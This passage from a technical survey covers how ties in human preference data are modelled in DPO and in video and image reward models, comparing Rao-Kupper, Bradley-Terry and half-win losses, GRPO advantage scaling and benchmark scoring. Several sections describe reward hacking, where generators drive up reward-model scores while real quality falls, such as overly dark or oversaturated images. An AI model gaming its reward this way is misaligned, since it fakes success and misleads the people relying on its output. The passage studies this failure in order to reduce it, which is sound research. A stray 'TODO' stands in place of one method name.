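A separate reward model judged the win rate, and AlpacaEval compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. The margin made no difference to accuracy but produced a win rate of almost 55%, about the same as the gains Liu and colleagues credit to their correction. The margin brought no benefit on AlpacaEval, so the separate reward model may simply favour something the margin encourages. With only 5,000 training pairs, the margin lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 61.5%, but the win rate was still 53.1%.

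These results weaken the case that modelling ties causes the higher win rates. They do not explain TODO's lead on RewardBench, where the fixed margin gained only 0.3 points. However, the two studies used different models and settings, and the effect of a margin depends on β.

Margins that reflect the strength of each preference did better. Setting the margin from the difference in UltraFeedback scores gave a win rate of 61.3% against ordinary DPO, while multiplying the loss by the same difference gave 53.7%. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by preference strength when they trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, because this had worked better than a margin on their earlier dataset. The best way to use preference strength may therefore differ between reward models and DPO.

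Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combined strength margins with an estimate of how noisy the preferences are for each prompt. They used the human strength labels in the HelpSteer datasets and left out ties. In their main version, the loss depends on

(Δ − m) / q,

where m is the margin and q is the noise scale of the prompt. The Rao-Kupper model does the opposite, fixing the noise and leaving the threshold to be estimated.

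They proved that known margins make it possible to separate q from the reward gaps only when the margins cannot be reproduced by giving each response a number and subtracting. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the margins are 1, 1 and 2. Giving the responses the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduces all three margins, so a change in the rewards can offset any change in q. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist, and the comparisons determine q. This result assumes that the value of (Δ − m)/q is known for each comparison, but real data contain only labels.

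Most prompts in their training data have only one pair, and a prompt with a single pair can never satisfy the condition, so they trained five auxiliary models and fitted one network that predicts q from features of the prompt. A version that also adjusts for response length won 68% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on one set of prompts and 65% on a larger one, counting ties as half-wins. This gain is larger than the one Chittepu and colleagues got from a fixed margin, but it reflects changes to the margin, the noise scale and the treatment of length together.

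### Ties that nobody labelled

A model can also estimate which pairs are ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats every pair as a mixture of three cases: the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the pair is effectively a tie. During training, the model's own reward gap sets the weight of each case. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

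The method's tie case does not correspond to an indifference threshold, because the method subtracts the average gap and divides by the standard deviation before setting the weights. If the average and standard deviation are both 2, a gap of 2 counts as the strongest evidence for a tie, and a gap of zero counts as evidence for a reversed label. The tie loss, log(1 + e^|Δ|), is also much stricter than the Rao-Kupper one. At a gap of 0.1, the gradient pulling the two scores together has magnitude 0.52, compared with 0.04 under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3.

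The main comparison includes neither a Rao-Kupper nor a Davidson model, so it cannot show whether either would have done as well. It includes label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in every winner. Label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 tests in the main set. Unlike giving half a win to each side of a tie, it softens every label and so also reduces the information in clear wins.

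### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The Rao-Kupper version of DPO both adds a margin on wins and uses a new loss on ties. The table shows which studies tested each combination of these changes with a fixed margin.

| | Ties left out | Ties given a winner | Ties as half-wins | Rao-Kupper loss on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin on wins | Chen, Guo | Chen, Liu, Guo, Chittepu | None | None |
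| Fixed margin on wins | Guo | Chittepu | None | Chen, Liu, Guo |

The comparisons in the table do not isolate the effect of ties. Chen and colleagues added ties to the clear pairs, so in the translation tasks their tie models were trained on twice as many pairs as DPO on clear pairs alone. Guo and colleagues kept the total at 20,000 pairs, so their tie-free sets contained more clear pairs than their sets with ties. No study estimated the threshold from its tie labels. *Reward Lightning* (2026) also fixes the threshold, using ν = 5 in a video reward model.

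The most important omission from these experiments is a run that counts each tie as half a win for each response. Picking a random winner for each tie adds noise that half-wins avoid. When a Rao-Kupper model beats ordinary DPO on the same ties, the whole gain could come from removing that noise, which a developer could do without a threshold by changing the label from 1 to ½.

A decisive experiment would train all eight combinations on the same pairs, using ties that people had declared. Annotators who declared a tie would also have to pick a winner. The runs that give ties a winner would then reflect real tie-breaking habits, such as a preference for longer responses, which coin flips would remove. The researchers would estimate ν from the labels in the full Rao-Kupper model and use the same margin in the other runs that have one. They would also try a margin tuned on separate data, since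 the best margin for training may differ from the annotators' threshold.

Each combination would need several random seeds and several values of β, so that the researchers could compare models that had drifted equally far from their starting point. Otherwise a method could look better only because it kept the model closer to that point. The researchers should also do one run with the tie labels moved to randomly chosen pairs. If the misplaced ties helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from limiting drift and not from the annotators' judgments about which pairs were tied.

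Human raters should judge the results, because every win rate quoted in this section comes from an automatic judge. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 decided comparisons, and detecting one of 53% takes about 2,200. If a margin raised the win rate by the same amount in every column, developers could adopt it and ignore ties. If counting ties as half-wins did as well as the Rao-Kupper loss, an "equal" button would be worth having, but the standard model would be enough. Only a further gain from combining the margin with the Rao-Kupper loss, at equal drift, would favour the threshold model itself.

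## Reward models trained on ties that people declared

The 2024 language-model experiments lacked a large dataset in which annotators could mark pairs as tied. Developers of video generators have since built one and trained reward models on it.

### VideoReward

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, describe VideoReward, a reward model for video generators. They gave 16,000 prompts to 12 generators and formed 182,000 pairs from the resulting 108,000 videos. Annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the video matches the prompt), and could declare a tie on any of them. Three people judged every pair, and another reviewer chose the label when they disagreed, so a tie label should seldom mean only that the annotators were split. The annotators also scored every video from 1 to 5.

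Ties were common in the separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs that the team built to test reward models. One of its accuracy measures includes ties. It tries every possible cut-off below which a reward gap counts as a tie, then keeps the most accurate one. If more than a third of pairs are ties, uninformative scores do best when every pair counts as a tie, and their accuracy equals the tie share. Random scores and three older reward models all reached 47.4 or 47.5% on visual quality and 59.0 or 59.1% on motion quality, so those must be roughly the tie shares. The result for random scores on text alignment implies that about 26% of those pairs were ties.

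Liu, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the same two-billion-parameter network. One used regression to predict the 1-to-5 scores, one used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with a winner, and one used the Rao-Kupper loss on all pairs, with ν fixed at 5. The table gives their accuracy on the benchmark, first with ties included and then without them.

| Reward model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
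|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 54.2 / 73.6% | 61.2 / 65.6% | 52.6 / 71.0% | 58.4 / 70.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 52.3 / 77.1% | 59.4 / 73.5% | 53.1 / 71.6% | 61.2 / 72.6% |
| Rao-Kupper | 60.5 / 76.3% | 64.6 / 72.4% | 53.6 / 72.1% | 61.5 / 73.4% |

With ties included, the Rao-Kupper model beat Bradley-Terry by 8.2 points on visual quality and 5.2 on motion quality, the two qualities with the most ties. On text alignment and overall quality, its lead was half a point or less. On decided pairs, the models differed by about a point at most, and neither was consistently ahead.

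The Bradley-Terry model scores 59.4% on motion, barely above the 59% that calling every pair a tie would score. Its reward gaps therefore contain almost no information about which pairs people considered equal. The scale of the gaps cannot explain this, because each model gets its own cut-off for calling a tie. The separate cut-offs make this test fairer than the one Chen and colleagues ran on translations, although the cut-offs were chosen on the test data.

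A plot of the gaps on validation pairs shows the same problem. The Bradley-Terry model gives many tied pairs sizeable gaps, while the Rao-Kupper model gives tied pairs gaps near zero and clear wins large ones. Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in DPO with ties constructed from automatic scores.

These results show that declared ties are useful, but they don't show that a reward model needs a threshold to use them. Regression, which has no threshold in its loss, beat Bradley-Terry on visual and motion quality when the evaluation counted ties, probably because it learned from videos with equal scores. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same ties as half-wins might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison did not include one.

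Fixing ν at 5 is also hard to justify with so many declared ties available. It implies that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time on every quality. The benchmark's tie shares require ν to be at least 3.9 for motion and at least 1.7 for text alignment, so the three thresholds may differ widely.

The team then used VideoReward to train a video generator with a form of DPO. They relabelled each training pair by averaging the reward model's scores for the three qualities and marking the video with the higher average as the winner. This step discards the information about ties, since a pair whose averages differ by 0.01 gets the same label as one whose averages differ by 3. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward may keep giving high scores while people see video quality fall markedly.

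### Peaks among good videos

Such failures, in which a generator gets high scores without doing what people want, are called reward hacking. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trace some of them to training on wins and losses alone. If every label ranks a good video above a bad one, the loss does not directly limit how far apart the scores of two good videos can be. The reward model can then give very high scores to good videos that share some superficial feature, and a generator trained on those scores will learn to produce that feature.

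The logistic loss barely penalizes such peaks. Suppose two good videos score 4 and 8 points above a bad one. The losses on the two wins are 0.018 and 0.0003, so training on them does almost nothing to bring the good videos' scores together. A label that ties the two good videos adds a loss of 2.02, which would fall to 0.69 if their scores were equal.

SoliReward infers ties from human judgments of single videos instead of having people declare them. Annotators marked each video "pass" or "fail" for physical plausibility and bodily deformities, and Lian and colleagues treated any two passing videos as tied, even if they came from different prompts. The researchers preferred this format because five annotators agreed more on single videos (κ = 0.49) than on comparisons (κ = 0.35). They acknowledge that it suits only qualities for which any difference between two passing videos is negligible.

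Their loss applies the half-win rule only to ties between good videos. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on 350,000 wins alone and with a Rao-Kupper model, then used each reward model to train the same video generator by reinforcement learning. VBench-2.0's human fidelity score measures how realistic and consistent the people in the videos look, and the motion score comes from VideoReward.

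| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Human fidelity after training | Motion score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Bradley-Terry, no ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties among good and among bad videos | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Half-wins, ties among good videos only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The half-win model improved human fidelity more than twice as much as Bradley-Terry did. Most of that lead came from the score for keeping a person's identity consistent, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score hardly changed. Half-wins also raised human fidelity with a simpler reward-model architecture, from 0.867 to 0.886. All these scores come from automatic metrics, but the motion metric, at least, does not favour SoliReward by design. A generator trained to maximise VideoReward's motion score reached only 0.161 on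 that metric.

The experiment shows that a standard Bradley-Terry model can benefit from ties without a threshold parameter. It does not show that half-wins are better than a threshold, because the Rao-Kupper model also trained on 150,000 ties between failing videos. A video with a slightly bent finger can fail just like one with a melting face, and labeling the two as equal adds errors whatever the loss. A fair comparison would give both losses the same ties among good videos.

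### Later adopters

*Reward Lightning*, published in July 2026, uses the same loss and threshold as VideoReward but derives its ties from ratings. Annotators graded each video from 1 to 3 on visual quality, motion and text alignment, and the last two grades counted double. Two videos tied if their weighted totals differed by one point or less, so a one-grade difference in visual quality alone was a tie, while a one-grade difference in motion alone produced a winner.

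Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the Rao-Kupper loss raised accuracy on VideoReward's benchmark from 71.9% to 72.2% with ties included and from 85.9% to 86.6% without them. On GenAI-Bench, a set of older, shorter videos, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.9% and from 76.7% to 78.4%. (Two tables in the paper label these columns in opposite ways, and the figures here follow its main results.)

Capping the score gap on easy pairs mattered far more. About a quarter of the training pairs were easy by design, such as a real video against a generated one. Training stopped widening the gap on an easy pair once it exceeded the average gap on hard pairs. Accuracy on VideoReward's benchmark was 72.2% with this cap and 62.2% without it. The cap and a tie label both keep scores from spreading too far, but the cap doesn't require ties. The full training objective printed in the paper includes the cap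 but no term for ties.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, kept VideoReward's architecture and tie-aware loss but trained on 160,000 pairs with no human labels. Each pair consisted of a generated video and a version made worse by changing one property, for example by shuffling its segments. Every pair therefore has a winner by construction, and the tie-aware loss reduces to Bradley-Terry with a fixed margin. They then trained a video generator with each reward model and asked people to compare the results. The generator trained with the new reward model won 55% of its comparisons, and the one trained with VideoReward won 43%. A third, whose reward model was VideoReward trained further on the constructed pairs, won 51%. Declared ties may still help, but in this study they mattered less than pairs that isolate a single property.

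### Small gaps in policy training

A reward model's errors on near-tied pairs affect users only through the model it trains. A developer can offset a uniform rescaling of the gaps by adjusting β, the weight of the KL penalty on drift, but this can't fully correct uneven compression. Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 5 and the developer splits the ties. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.28, or 56% of its size, while a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.15, or 72%. If the developer lowers β to restore the small gap, the large gap has the effect of a gap of 3.8 instead of 3.

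Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales the rewards itself. For each prompt, the model being trained produces a group of samples, and the reward model scores them. The training signal for sample i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / σ_r,

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight samples have evenly spaced scores from 3.000 to 3.007, their advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53. Evenly spaced scores from 0 to 7 give exactly the same advantages.

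Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They show that the training gradient is proportional to 1/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so GRPO magnifies smaller reward differences more. The KL penalty cannot offset this as it usually would, because with σ_r held constant, maximising the advantage with penalty weight β is the same as maximising the raw reward with weight βσ_r. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt's samples and 0.01 for another's, the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker for the second prompt.

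Random errors in these tiny gaps should partly cancel out over many groups, but systematic errors add up. Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, against several reward models. With UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark, and with HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated. Either could happen if the reward model scored such images slightly higher and GRPO turned that small difference into a full-sized training signal whenever the samples were otherwise alike.

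They replaced the scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The table shows results on their own benchmark of how well images match prompts and on the existing T2I-CompBench.

| Reward used in training | Their benchmark | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 46.8 |
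| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 50.2 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.5 | 51.9 |

The generator trained on win rates also did best on four measures of image quality, including UnifiedReward's own score. But its rewards came from a different judge, a model that reasons before choosing, as well as a different formula, so better judgments could explain part of the gains. Training on the same UnifiedReward scores without dividing by σ_r would test the explanation more directly.

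Near-ties remain a problem with win rates because the judge must pick a winner in every pair. If it ranks eight almost identical images consistently, their win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, however small the differences. If it guesses, the win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and GRPO scales this noise up to the same size as real differences. Letting the judge declare ties would solve this, since eight images judged equal would all have a win rate of one half and produce no signal.

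Win rates limit the effect of outliers. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven equal ones, its advantage computed from raw scores is 2.65. With win rates and a consistent ranking, the best image's advantage is only 1.53.

A reward model trained on ties can also remove outliers, but it cannot stop small gaps from being magnified. If all eight samples are good, it gives them nearly equal scores, and dividing by σ_r enlarges the remaining differences. Ties help more when the group has both good and bad samples. Suppose four bad videos score 0 and four good ones score 3, 4, 5 and 8. The good videos then have advantages of 0.18, 0.53, 0.88 and 1.94, so training mostly moves the model toward the one that scored 8. If tie labels bring all four good videos to a score of 5, each has an advantage of 1.

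Lian and colleagues found that half-win training reduced the advantages of top-ranked videos, which they attribute to the narrower range of scores among good videos. But if all the scores in a group shrink by the same factor, the advantages don't change, because they are divided by σ_r, which shrinks by that factor too. The reduction must therefore come from a change in the pattern of scores, such as fewer scores far above the rest of the group.

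### What benchmarks count

VideoReward's results also depend on whether the test includes ties. On visual quality, the Rao-Kupper model led by 8.2 points with ties included and trailed by 0.8 points without them. A benchmark without ties would have hidden the model's main advantage, and most tests of text reward models leave ties out. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still measures text reward models by accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, where every pair has a better and a worse response.

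Reward models with similar accuracy on decided pairs can also differ in ways that matter in training. Lian and colleagues added a second loss that trained their reward model to classify single videos as pass or fail. Accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.3%, but the human fidelity of the generator trained with this reward model fell from 0.900 to 0.883.

Reward models can also produce ties, by giving two samples the same score. IsoVRBench contains 8,000 pairs with a known winner, so a tie means the model missed a real difference, and the benchmark's main table counts it as an error. Leaving ties out, as published benchmarks usually do, changes the ranking of the nine reward models.

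| Reward model | Tied pairs | Accuracy, ties as errors | Accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.6% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% (5th) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5th) | 70.3% (3rd) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 71.3% (2nd) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.7% (9th) |

These ties mostly reflect how finely a model scores. LiFT uses only ten distinct scores and gives one of them to 40% of videos, while PickScore and VideoReward each produce about 15,000. Counting ties as errors scores a tie lower than a random guess would score on average, while leaving them out lets a model tie on hard pairs without lowering its accuracy. Giving ties half credit, the average for guessing, puts VisionReward sixth, at about 68.5%.

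People used ties accurately in this task. Li and colleagues let human raters declare ties and included 64 control pairs of identical videos. The raters marked all 64 as ties and still picked the intended winner in 96% of the other pairs.

For text, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with several equally valid answers per prompt. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it scores "red" 5.0, "blue" 4.5, "green" 4.0 and "brown" 3.5. The order is correct, but the model fails the second requirement because red and green differ by 1.0, while green and brown differ by only 0.5.

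Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this result. The test therefore detects uneven gaps but ignores uniform shrinkage.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry models can do well on this test. One that Malik and colleagues trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.3, compared with 76.4 for an eight-billion-parameter version. The reward model with the best overall result on the benchmark scored 81.2. A larger network may therefore learn, without a tie-aware loss, that several answers are equally good, at least when the alternatives are plainly wrong. The test is less informative about whether people care about slight differences in style, as in the two replies on running.

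*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the other five parts of RewardBench 2 but drops the ties test because it does not fit the paper's evaluation method, which uses one right answer and three wrong ones.

### The nearest studies of text

The text studies closest to VideoReward's experiment are by Zhang and colleagues, who used MultiPref, and Guo and colleagues, who used Chatbot Arena votes. Both used declared ties. But Zhang and colleagues' threshold model also let the noise vary, so its results do not isolate the effect of the threshold, and Guo and colleagues used DPO without a separate reward model.

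Neither study compared regression, Bradley-Terry and Rao-Kupper reward models on the same human labels, which Liu, Liu and colleagues did for video. MultiPref would allow that comparison, with half-wins as a fourth method, but it is less than a tenth the size of VideoReward's dataset.
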